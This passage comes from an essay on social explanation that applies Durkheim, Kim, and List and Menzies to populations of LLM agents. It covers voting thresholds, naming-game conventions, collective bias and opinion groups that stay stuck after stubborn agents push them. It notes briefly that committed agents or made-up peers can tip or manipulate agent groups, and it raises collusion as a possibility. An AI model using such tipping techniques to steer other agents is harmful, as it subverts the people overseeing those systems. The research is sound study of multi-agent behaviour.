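Individualists should hesitate before using this argument against Durkheim, because it also applies to individuals. An agent's vote supervenes on its model's weights, the text in its context and the state of the chips that run it. The same premises then imply that agent 3's vote caused nothing either, and that only the electrical states of the chips were causes. Weber's understandable individuals would lose their causal role along with Durkheim's social facts. This gives us reason to doubt the exclusion principle, but it doesn't show what is wrong with it.

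### Programming for an outcome

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reply that a property can explain an outcome without producing it. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules struck the glass and broke a bond. But if those molecules had been elsewhere, others would very probably have done the same, because the water was boiling. They say the boiling "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that some electrical process or other will carry out a step, although the program itself moves no electrons.

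In the same way, "at least six agree" programs for the release. It guarantees that the votes fall in one of the 386 arrangements that trigger the counter, and the actual arrangement then triggers it. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* places Jackson and Pettit among the "conciliationists", who accept causes at both levels and see no harm in the duplication. But Jackson and Pettit distinguish a property that is relevant to an outcome from one that produces it, and here only the votes produce the release. On this account, a social fact could explain what people do, but it would not exert the force on them that Durkheim thought it did.

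### Causes of the right size

Stephen Yablo's reply gives the group a larger causal role. In his view, a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the effect depends on and leaving out the rest. He imagines a pigeon trained to peck at all red objects and at nothing else. It sees a crimson target and pecks. Being crimson was sufficient for the peck, and being red supervenes on being crimson, so the exclusion principle implies that the redness did not cause the peck. Yablo thinks that the cause was the redness rather than the specific shade, because "It pecked because the target was crimson" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet one.

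James Woodward applies the idea to an experiment on monkeys. Researchers at Caltech recorded single neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach, and used their average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate, so the exact sequence on one occasion is too specific to be the cause of the movement.

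List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn proportionality into a test. A property *F* makes a difference to *G* if and only if two conditions hold:

- in all the most similar situations where *F* is present, *G* is present;
- in all the most similar situations where *F* is absent, *G* is absent.

If a drug cures patients at any ordinary dose of 150 mg or more, then a patient who took 150 mg recovered because the dose was at least 150 mg. Describing the cause as "more than 50 mg" fails the first condition, since 100 mg cures nobody, and describing it as "exactly 150 mg" fails the second, since 200 mg would also have worked.

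Kim would say that this changes the subject, because by "cause" he means something that generates its effect. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained this notion well, and that it cannot mean sufficiency alone. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but does not cause it. They also point out that researchers use randomised trials to find difference-makers, and that we need difference-makers to control an outcome. Someone who wants to prevent a harmful release can therefore use List and Menzies's sense of "cause", whatever metaphysicians conclude about Kim's.

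### What each description of the vote can answer

Suppose agents 1 to 7 vote yes and agents 8 to 10 vote no. The group-level property "at least six agree" meets both of List and Menzies's conditions, because the release follows in all 386 arrangements of votes that have the property and in none of the 638 that lack it.

The exact arrangement meets only the first condition. It was sufficient for the release, but the release did not depend on it. Of the other 1,023 arrangements, 385 also lead to a release. The ten most similar arrangements each differ by a single vote, so they have either six or eight votes in favour, and the software still goes out. List and Menzies call this result downwards exclusion, meaning that the group-level cause excludes the member-level one. Kim's argument implies the reverse.

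The list of votes still has some use. Suppose two observers both know the threshold, but one knows only that at least six agents agreed, while the other knows every vote.

| What if … | Knowing only "at least six agreed" | Knowing every vote |
|---|---|---|
| a different group of six or more had agreed? | Release | Release |
| fewer than six had agreed? | No release | No release |
| agent 3 had voted no? | Cannot tell | Release |
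| agents 3 and 4 had both voted no? | Cannot tell | No release |
| the threshold had been eight? | Cannot tell | No release |

The observer with the full list can answer every question, as Sober would expect. But they do so by counting the votes and comparing the total with the threshold, and never use the fact that agent 3 agreed and agent 8 did not.

The number of votes also determines whether any single agent made a difference. If exactly six agree, which happens in 210 of the 386 arrangements, each of the six could have stopped the release alone. In the other 176, no single agent could have stopped it, so an investigator who checked whether the release depended on each agent's vote would clear all ten, even though they released the software between them.

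### Why the answer depends on the group

List and Menzies do not hold that higher-level causes always win. Two small changes to the vote show what it depends on.

First, suppose the program also requires agent 3's consent. Of the 386 arrangements with at least six votes in favour, 130 no longer lead to a release because they lack agent 3's vote. A majority of at least six is therefore no longer sufficient, and explaining releases by the size of the majority will sometimes be wrong. The cause is a majority that includes agent 3, so the explanation has to name a member. Yablo's pigeon would be in a similar position if its trainer had taught it to peck only at crimson.

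If that requirement is dropped and agents 7 to 10 are instead instructed always to vote no, only 64 arrangements remain possible, and a release occurs only when agents 1 to 6 all agree. The exact arrangement now makes a difference, and so does "at least six agree", because within these 64 arrangements one holds exactly when the other does. Both levels contain a cause, and neither excludes the other. List and Menzies prove that this can happen only when the higher-level cause is sensitive to its realisation, meaning that the effect would disappear if different lower-level states realised the same higher-level state. Here the instructions leave only one arrangement that can realise "at least six agree".

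The program and the threshold are the same as in the original vote, but what four of the agents would do in other circumstances has changed. Telling whether a group-level cause excludes a member-level one therefore requires knowing something about the members. This is awkward for Durkheim, who wanted sociologists to find social causes without going through individual psychology.

It also points to a weakness in the test, because someone has to decide which alternative situations are similar enough to count. List and Menzies suggest that scientists usually expect a higher-level cause to keep its effect when it is realised differently, and they accept that the standard depends on context and discipline. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, goes further and questions whether the exclusion principle fails for difference-making at all. He builds an alternative theory on Yablo's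 earlier work.

In Sawyer's version for societies, a social property can cause individuals to act without their being aware of it, just as a state of mind can influence neurons that are not aware of it. Cresswell objects that people, unlike neurons, form ideas of the group they belong to, and that Sawyer's own studies of improvised theatre count against him. In the vote, ten agents that never see the total can still bring about a release, so awareness is not always necessary. But a convention usually has to enter an agent's context before the agent can follow it, and the group's state then affects the agent through something researchers can read.

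Together, these philosophers remove one reason for refusing to study groups, though none of them gives a reason to stop studying members. An outcome can depend on a group's state even if the group consists only of agents and the software between them. To test whether it does, a researcher can see what happens when different agents put the group into the same state. For the unanimous teams, a researcher could produce the same agreement in two ways, by independent checking and by copying, and compare the error rates. If the rates differ as much as 2% and 20%, "the team agreed" is too coarse an explanation.

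## Conventions that differ from what the members prefer

In the voting example, each of the ten agents voted once and a program counted the votes. Groups also settle things without a vote, through many small interactions between members, and the result can be an option that most members would not have chosen on their own. The best evidence of this in AI agents comes from the naming game, in which players try to agree on a word. The game is simple enough for researchers to trace how individual agents' choices lead to a group convention.

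### How the game works

Researchers had already run the naming game with simple programs and with human volunteers when Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave it to language models. One encounter goes like this:

1. The software picks two agents at random from the population.
2. It shows each of them the permitted words in a fresh random order, along with a record of that agent's last five encounters: its own word, its partner's word and the points it got.
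3. Each agent picks a word without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The software adds the encounter to both records and drops the oldest one if a record now has more than five.

The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asks what Player 1 should pick. It does not mention a population or a change of partner, so an agent's record of five rounds with five different partners looks like five rounds with the same one. Agents earn nothing for agreement across the group and never learn which words the others are using.

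In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters. Early encounters mostly failed. Several letters then became about equally popular, until eventually every agent used the same one. Three of the four models reached agreement by about the 15th population round, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. A population round has as many encounters as the group has agents, so by the 15th round each agent had been in about thirty. Groups of 200 agents and groups that could choose from the whole alphabet also reached agreement.

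The four models are Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact numbers may not hold for current models. Other models can probably reach agreement too. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports naming games with other models, and those that reached agreement did so at least twice as fast as the simple programs in the classical version of the game. One small model failed to agree in one run out of three.

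### Balanced agents and lopsided groups

The groups settled on "A" when they could choose from the whole alphabet, because agents overwhelmingly pick "A" before interacting with anyone. This is a shared disposition and needs no social explanation. The main experiment used ten letters that did not include "A". Some of these letters became the convention much more often than others, even for the two models whose first choices were evenly spread. This is collective bias, in which a population settles on one option more often than its members' first-move preferences imply.

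Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for its origin in a smaller game with only two letters, Q and M:

| Model | First choices of M | Runs that ended on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
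| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the four models had a statistically significant first-move preference, but both newer Llama models ended on M every time. Claude's 26 to 14 split is weak evidence, since a fair coin would split 40 runs at least that unevenly about one time in twelve.

For the last two columns, the researchers started each group in full agreement on one letter and included some committed agents, which always said the other letter. Below a critical number of committed agents, the group stayed mixed, and at that number everyone else switched. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. Here the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, so some groups switched only when most of their members were committed agents. It usually took more committed agents to overturn the letter that groups tended to settle on anyway.

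An agent that departs from an established convention loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, but this pressure does not guarantee that the convention will last. Llama 3.1 groups that started in complete agreement on Q switched to M even without any committed agents.

### Where the imbalance comes from

All 40 Llama 3.1 groups ended on M because of how the model responds to experience, not because of its first-move preferences. After a match, an agent nearly always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switches to its partner's. M gets 50.8% of choices in the first encounter and 48.7% in the second, so a tester who stopped there would have found no preference, or at most a slight one for Q.

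The letters part ways in the third encounter. The table gives the probability that an agent will now say the word its last partner said:

| The agent's first two encounters | Last partner said M | Last partner said Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| A match, then a mismatch | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| A mismatch, then a match | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Two matches | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The two memories in each row are the same except that Q and M are swapped, so an agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns. Llama 3.1 is more likely to follow its partner to M than to Q in every row, and the difference is large after two mismatches.

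These eight memories are about equally likely, so averaging over them gives an agent a 0.563 chance overall of saying M in its third encounter. Nearly four-fifths of the excess over 0.5 comes from agents that have failed twice. The imbalance then grows, because when more agents say M, an agent that says M is more likely to get a match, and an agent that gets a match repeats its word.

It is unclear why the model responds unequally to two arbitrary letters. Later training to follow instructions cannot fully explain it. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings that the model chose equally often at first. By the second encounter, the model chose one of them with a probability of 0.63.

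### Did the models know how the game ends?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may only be reproducing text from their training data. Social scientists have published a great deal about games of this kind, and the training data probably includes it. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

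Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models did not interpret the game as one played in a population. They asked several models whether Player 1 was facing one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. In a game with one opponent, it makes sense to keep using the first word that works. If the agents in a population did this rigidly, some pairs would settle on Q and others on M, and the group would never agree. The literature also gives no reason why M should become the convention rather than Q.

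Barrie and Törnberg may still be right that training on human text taught the models to repeat what works, and that groups agree partly for this reason. But that explains why groups agree on a letter, whereas collective bias concerns which letter they agree on. How the agents acquired their dispositions also matters little for the choice between levels of explanation, even if they learned them from economics papers.

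A second objection is that the experimenters' program deletes an agent's other words after a match, which by itself makes another match on the same word more likely. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) later simulated agents that keep a record of their last five encounters whatever the outcome, and nearly all of those populations also reached agreement.

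### A table that replaces the model

Flint and colleagues ran those simulations mainly to find out what happens in groups of different sizes, up to a million agents. Running a language model for every choice would have cost far too much, so they measured the model's response policy once, in full, and had the simulated agents look up their choices in it.

They could do this because the game is so small. With two words, an encounter has four possible forms, and a memory contains at most five encounters, so the number of possible memories is

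1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

For each memory they gave the model the corresponding prompt and read the scores *w*₁ and *w*₂ that it assigned to the two words as the next piece of output. The probability of the first word is then

*q* = e^(*w*₁/*T*) / (e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*)),

where the temperature *T*, here 0.5, controls how random the output is. The first of the 1,365 entries, for an empty memory, is the first-move preference. The whole table is the response policy.

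In the preprint of the same study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked the method by asking one model to choose 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible memories of three encounters. The observed frequencies differed significantly from the table in four of the 64 cases, about as many as expected by chance. Groups of live models also behaved much like simulated groups.

The study covered four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ, which belongs to the Qwen family) and eleven pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction changed the members' first-move preferences in three ways, which all occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o:

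- It amplified them. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose it more often still.
- It created a preference where there had been none. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- It reversed them. Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that mostly settled on "gay".

The classical naming game, in which programs have a fixed bias that does not depend on memory, produces only amplification.

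### Why the number of agents matters

GPT-4o groups that chose between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and practically all with a thousand. Flint and colleagues found the same tendency for every model and pair of words. Outcomes became more predictable as groups grew, and above some threshold every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was only two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about ten thousand for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

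When Llama agents chose between "straight" and "gay", the size of the group changed which word it favoured. A single agent prefers "straight", and the preference shifts to "gay" only in groups of six or more. In a very small group, an early match can establish a convention within a few encounters, so the first choices strongly influence the outcome. In a larger group, agents that have matched on one word keep meeting agents that have matched on the other. They therefore make many more choices with mixed memories, and the rest of the response policy determines those choices.

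Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the role of luck with a model in which agents earn no points. Each agent has a probability *x* of using one of two labels, such as "Cat" rather than "Dog". When a speaker says a label, the listener moves its own probability a fraction *α* of the way towards that label. If speakers could transmit *x* itself, a perfectly balanced group would stay balanced. But a speaker that is undecided still has to say one label, which gives the listener one-sided evidence that it may pass on. A group with no preference can therefore reach agreement.

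One message can shift the average of *N* agents by at most *α*/*N*. In a large group, the chance effects of individual messages therefore tend to cancel out, and even a weak bias has time to determine the outcome. When Tanaka ran the game with GPT-4o, groups of eight agents settled on different winners from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

### The equation for very large groups

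For populations so large that luck no longer matters, Flint and colleagues derived an equation from the table. Let *x*ₖ be the fraction of agents that currently have memory *k*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after it meets an agent with memory *j*. An agent that takes part in an encounter exchanges its old memory for a new one. The term −*x*ₖ counts the agents that give up memory *k*, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it. A random pair consists of an agent with memory *i* and a partner with memory *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, because any agent can meet any other.

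The values of *P*ₖ come from the table. For example, the agent says the first word and its partner the second with probability *q*(*i*)(1 − *q*(*j*)). The agent then adds this encounter to its memory and, if the memory was already full, removes the oldest encounter.

The population stops changing when every agent remembers five matches on the same word and such a memory makes an agent certain to repeat that word. This agreement is stable if, after a few memories are changed, calculation shows that the disturbance dies out. In most cases, either only agreement on the usual winner is stable, or agreement on either word is stable but a population that starts with empty memories settles on the usual winner. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, and large populations keep using both words indefinitely.

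### What predicts the group

The study predicted the groups' behaviour from a table of 1,365 entries, all of which came from a single model that answered prompts alone. In a press statement about the study, Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, writes that a model can pass tests on its own and its copies can still produce outcomes nobody chose together. The study's method contradicts Quadir's further claim that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it". Testing only the first move is not enough, however, because an agent may have made thirty choices by the time its group agrees, and it made only one of them with an empty memory.

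The response policy is not sufficient by itself, because the outcome also depends on who meets whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put agents with the same stored tables on different networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. In populations of 100,000, "she" beat "he" in every run when any agent could meet any other, and "he" won every run when each agent had four fixed contacts. (How many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention also depends on their place in the network.)

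Fixed contacts made an even clearer difference to a Llama population choosing between "young" and "old". With a thousand or more agents, the population always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours, but never when any agent could meet any other. When Passaro and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at four but reshuffled them before every encounter, the population again failed to agree. Because the agents, their policies and their number of contacts were unchanged, the outcome depended on whether agents kept meeting the same partners, which is a fact about the relations between them.

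When a population contains several models, one also needs to know each model's policy. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the stronger model's convention takes over in mixed groups. It attributes this to models' tendency to repeat the majority word in their memory, which is stronger in larger models, but leaves open whether one could measure that tendency outside the group.

We can predict the convention from the agents' response policies together with the rule of interaction, but not from their first-move preferences. The rule of interaction here includes how many agents there are, how the software pairs them and what it lets them remember.

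### A Durkheimian and an individualist reading

Durkheim explained the division of labour by the size and density of a society, and the reversal at six agents fits that approach. A group of two Llama agents and a group of two dozen have identical members, so the members can't explain why the larger group favours "gay" and the smaller one doesn't, but the size of the group does. In the same way, the network explains why one GPT-4o population uses "she" and another uses "he". No agent aims at the outcome, since none has any information that there is a group.

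An individualist can point to another word pair, "her" and "his", where groups of Qwen and Phi agents settle on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settle on "his". The group size, points and pairing rule are the same, and the agents' first-move preferences are nearly identical. Only the agents' responses to experience differ, so those must explain the different outcomes. Durkheim's argument from the constancy of human nature does not apply here.

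Each reading is correct about the comparison it makes. The experiments count against the narrowest form of individualism, which explains a convention by the preferences each member has in isolation. They count equally against Durkheim's rule that a psychological explanation of a social fact is always false, at least if a response policy can stand in for psychology. An individualist whose explanation includes the group's size and network can account for all of these results.

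How much a particular agent's history matters also depends on group size. Above the threshold, many different sequences of encounters lead to the same word, so the actual sequence does not explain the choice of word, just as the exact list of votes did not explain the release of the software. In a group of three or ten, a few early accidents can determine the word, and explaining why the group uses "White" may require going through the record of who met whom.

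In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) count a regularity as a norm only if members maintain it by affecting something the others have at stake, and only if similar groups could have settled on a different one. Driving on the left qualifies because other countries drive on the right. A race between trading firms for the fastest connection does not, since it always ends at the highest speed available. By this standard, a naming-game population above its threshold has no norm, because it always reaches the same word. Another word that would be stable does not count as an alternative if no group ever reaches it.

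This definition of norms is reasonable, but it would be a poor test of whether a pattern is social. Large groups of Llama agents always settle on "gay" even though a single agent prefers "straight", so an outcome can be inevitable and still require interaction.

### What "misalignment" means here

In AI safety, misalignment usually means that a system pursues something its developers or users do not want. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for a gap between what the agents prefer individually and what the group settles on. They note that this does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values, and they take no position on which word a group ought to choose. A Llama group that agrees on "gay" has done the task correctly, because the agents are told to match and earn 100 points for matching on either word.

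They also warn that the tables apply only to this task, because a model might respond differently to the same two words in an ordinary conversation. They found that groups still developed biases that grew with size when agents could add a short justification to each choice, but have not yet checked whether reversals also occur under those conditions. They suspect that size also matters for collusion and deception, but nobody can infer that from a game about words.

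The reversal matters for testing whether or not it is called "misalignment", because a developer who tested five Llama agents before deploying fifty would have seen no sign of it.

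## Groups that keep a position their members would not choose

Large groups in the naming game settle on the same word in repeated runs if they start with empty memories. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler setting in which the same agents may end up agreeing on either of two opposite positions, depending on the starting point.

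### Fifty agents and two opinions

The groups usually had 50 agents, all running the same model. Each agent started with one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". The software then picked one agent at random, gave it a list of every other agent's opinion, and told it to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. The reply replaced the agent's old opinion, and the software picked the next agent.

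The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt did not even tell an agent what it had supported itself. It offered no reward for agreement either. Because the software shuffled the list and invented new names every time, an agent could respond only to how many others held each opinion. The researchers describe the state of the group by its collective opinion,

*m* = (supporters of A − supporters of B) / (size of the group).

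It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split.

The study tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as pizza or pasta. One pair was "gender self-identification" (A) and "biological sex classification" (B). Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always moved to A. When 15 agents started with A and 35 with B, some runs ended in agreement on A and others on B. When only five started with A, nearly every run ended on B.

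This did not happen with every question or every model. Gemma groups always came to support renewable energy, even when nearly all their members started out supporting fossil fuels. Groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B always moved towards gender self-identification. De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" when a group holds the opposite of the position it would reach from an even split, regardless of which position is right.

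### Majority and leaning

For almost every model and pair of opinions, one formula gave a good fit to the probability that an agent picks A:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. *β* measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. If *β* is 0, the agent picks at random, and if it is large, the agent nearly always sides with even a small majority. *h* is the model's own leaning, which is positive if the model favours A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, where *β* measures how strongly atoms line up with one another and *h* represents an outside magnetic field.

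The researchers inferred *h* from replies that agents gave with a group in view, not by asking agents alone. So the position that members "would not choose" is the one they would usually reject if the others were evenly split. In the stuck state, nearly every agent does choose it. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes a separate study, by some of the same researchers, that did test models alone. Models comparing the lengths of lines were right every time when alone, but began to give the wrong answer when the prompt indicated that other participants had chosen it.

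### When a group can stay stuck

We can work out from the formula whether a group can hold a position against its leaning. Count a reply of A as 1 and a reply of B as −1. An agent's average reply is then 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)). If this is higher than *m*, new replies move the group towards A, and if it is lower, they move the group towards B. Apart from chance, the group stays where it is when

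*m* = tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)).

Suppose the model leans towards A. The equation always has a solution in which most agents support A. The group can get stuck on B only if there is also a solution with negative *m* to which the group returns after a small disturbance. On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. A stronger leaning shifts the curve to the left, until at some value *h*_c it only just touches the diagonal on the negative side. Three steps give this value:

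1. Where the curve touches the diagonal, both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is *β*(1 − tanh²(*β*(*m* + *h*))), and tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) equals *m* at this point, so *β*(1 − *m*²) = 1.
2. It follows that *m* = −*s*, where *s* = √(1 − 1/*β*).
3. Putting −*s* into the equation for the group gives −*s* = tanh(*β*(*h*_c − *s*)), and therefore *h*_c = *s* − artanh(*s*)/*β*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

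A group can keep a position its members would not choose if *β* is greater than 1 and the group's leaning, in either direction, is weaker than *h*_c. If *β* is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal and crosses it only once, so the group has only one position it can settle in.

For *β* = 2, *s* is about 0.707 and artanh(*s*) about 0.881, so *h*_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. Two models with leanings just below and just above this limit behave very differently in groups, though they look much alike when the others are evenly split:

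| *β* = 2 | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent picks A when the others are evenly split | 69% | 77% |
| Chance that an agent picks A when 13% of the group supports it | 10% | 15% |
| Final support for A if nearly everyone starts with B | 6% | 99% |

The last row follows from the middle one. When 13% of the group supports A, support shrinks if each new reply has a 10% chance of being A. If the chance is 15%, support grows, and more agents join A as its share rises. With *h* = 0.2, a group of 50 needs more than about 14 supporters of A before it tends to move towards A.

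A finite group that is stuck can eventually leave its position by chance. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) extends the same kind of equation to groups that mix several types of agent and to three or more options, and notes that chance blurs the sharp limit in finite groups. A group of 50 with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2 would need an average of roughly 150 replies per agent to return by chance from B to an even split. The wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, so a group of several hundred is stuck permanently for practical purposes.

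A stronger pull of the majority raises the limit. At *β* = 5, *h*_c is about 0.61, so groups can get stuck against much stronger leanings. A group that started far enough on the wrong side could get stuck on any opinion pair inside the limit. This was more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini). The percentages also depend on the prompt. The curve kept its shape under five wordings, but *β* and *h* changed enough to move some pairs across the limit.

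To check the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues picked 20 pairs at random for each of the nine models and ran each pair ten times, starting with about 95% of the agents on the side the model leaned against. As predicted, groups inside the calculated limit mostly stayed where they had started, and groups outside it moved to the side the model leaned towards.

### Stubborn agents that come and go

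A group that starts evenly split settles on the position its members lean towards, so something has to push it to the opposite position. In another experiment, the researchers added stubborn agents that always supported the opposite position, and later removed them. With 35 stubborn agents among 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the group switched from gender self-identification to biological sex classification and stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. On energy, the group returned to renewable energy once the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

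The researchers also changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 in favour of B to none, then to 30 in favour of A, and back again. The group often held opposite opinions at the same number of stubborn agents, depending on the direction of the change, because it kept its old position until the pressure passed a tipping point. This dependence on the path is called hysteresis. It also occurs in iron, which can stay magnetised after the magnet is removed.

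Repeating the derivation with the stubborn agents on the list gives the number needed to tip a group, and these predictions closely matched the observed tipping points. In the example with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn supporters of B to tip a group of 50 away from A. Removing them does not bring the group back, but adding about two stubborn supporters of A would, because the group's own leaning favours A. Adding a few agents may therefore be a better way to repair such a group than removing the ones that tipped it.

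### Agents that differ, argue or see only some of the others

In these experiments, all agents in a group were identical, each agent saw all the others, and each reply had to be one of two opinions. If a reply named neither, the agent's old opinion stayed in place, so a refusal looked the same as a decision to keep that opinion. The researchers ran most of the models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and GPT-5 mini with as little as possible. No exact replication seems to have appeared since May 2026, but several studies relax one or more of these conditions.

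In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and let agents give opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. On debatable subjects such as remote work, groups ended close to their starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude and of GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points lower than averaging would have put them, while Gemini groups averaged. So the starting point matters even when agents don't have to choose between two opinions, though a strong enough leaning overrides it in some models. But groups that average have no tipping point, so the abrupt shifts in experiments with two opinions may come partly from having only two.

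El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, relaxed more of the conditions at once. They gave each of 32 agents its own persona or expertise, connected them in networks of friendly and unfriendly ties, and had them exchange written arguments for eight rounds. Across more than 10,000 groups, a formula of the same family predicted the agents' next opinions, scoring 75% to 86% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Given only the first opinions, it scored 61% to 77%. It also did well on a mixed group of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 agents, which suggests that the combination of social pull and leaning is not limited to identical agents.

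But those groups did not always keep their initial majority. On mathematics questions, majorities that began with the wrong answer switched to the right one more often than the reverse, and agents with the right answer had more influence. The experiments with 50 agents could not have shown such an effect, because their agents saw only a list of names and opinions, which gave them no reasons to consider. El and colleagues also found that the type of outcome often changed when they repeated a run with the same personas, network and question.

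A response measured where every agent sees all the others may not hold on a network. Baumann and Starnini tried assuming it would in their simulation of posts, giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. When they applied this response to the proportion of contacts that had shared a post, they predicted that posts would spread through every network from the smallest number of initial sharers, but when they applied it to the number of contacts, they predicted hardly any spread. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) treats a model's fitted parameters as a profile that carries over between networks, but this relies on a restrictive assumption about how agents influence each other.

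The shape of the network also affects how easily a few agents can tip a group. Passaro and colleagues measured this for conventions in the naming game. On their most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to tip a group was 3% when those agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. For most models, groups on networks were easier to tip than groups in which any agent could meet any other.

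Some groups move back after being pushed to one side. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) used 12 agents that met in pairs and remembered their last five encounters. When the researchers removed or replaced the agents that had been pushing the group, its average behaviour returned towards its earlier level. This is consistent with the formula, because the response they measured was too flat to allow a second stable state. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models with a weak pull towards the majority in the experiments with 50 agents.

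Newer models may feel a much stronger pull toward the majority. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, remeasured *β* on six models for choices where neither option is better, using a formula from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) that omits *h*. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified even a slight majority perfectly at every group size. GPT-4o got worse as the list grew longer, but not if the prompt gave it the totals. So *β* partly measures how well a model can count. If models that count perfectly also followed majorities on political questions, almost no leaning would be strong enough to keep their groups from getting stuck. But Yang's Claude groups abandoned a flat Earth wherever they started, which suggests that counting well does not always lead to conformity.

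### What explains the stuck state

Two groups of 50 Gemma agents can face the same question, with no stubborn agents in either, and disagree. One supports gender self-identification, while the other supports biological sex classification because it once contained 35 stubborn agents. The agents in both groups have the same weights, instructions and response policy, and none has any memory, so nothing in their individual makeup can explain the disagreement. Durkheim's argument from the constancy of human nature applies here, and the explanation is the second group's earlier composition.

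It does not matter much which agents hold which opinion, because the next agent sees only how many dissenters there are. In a group of 50, any of 19,600 different sets of three dissenters would give it the same count, which makes this a clear case of multiple realisation.

An individualist can answer that *β* and *h* describe how a single agent responds. A developer can measure both by showing one agent lists with different majorities, and the lists can be invented. De Marzo and colleagues point out that someone could manipulate a lone model with made-up peers. So before running any group, a developer could calculate whether it can get stuck. The agents' dispositions also explain what the group's history does not: why 35 stubborn agents had a lasting effect on one question and 225 had none on another. A group's history determines which position it holds only if its members' dispositions allow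 two.

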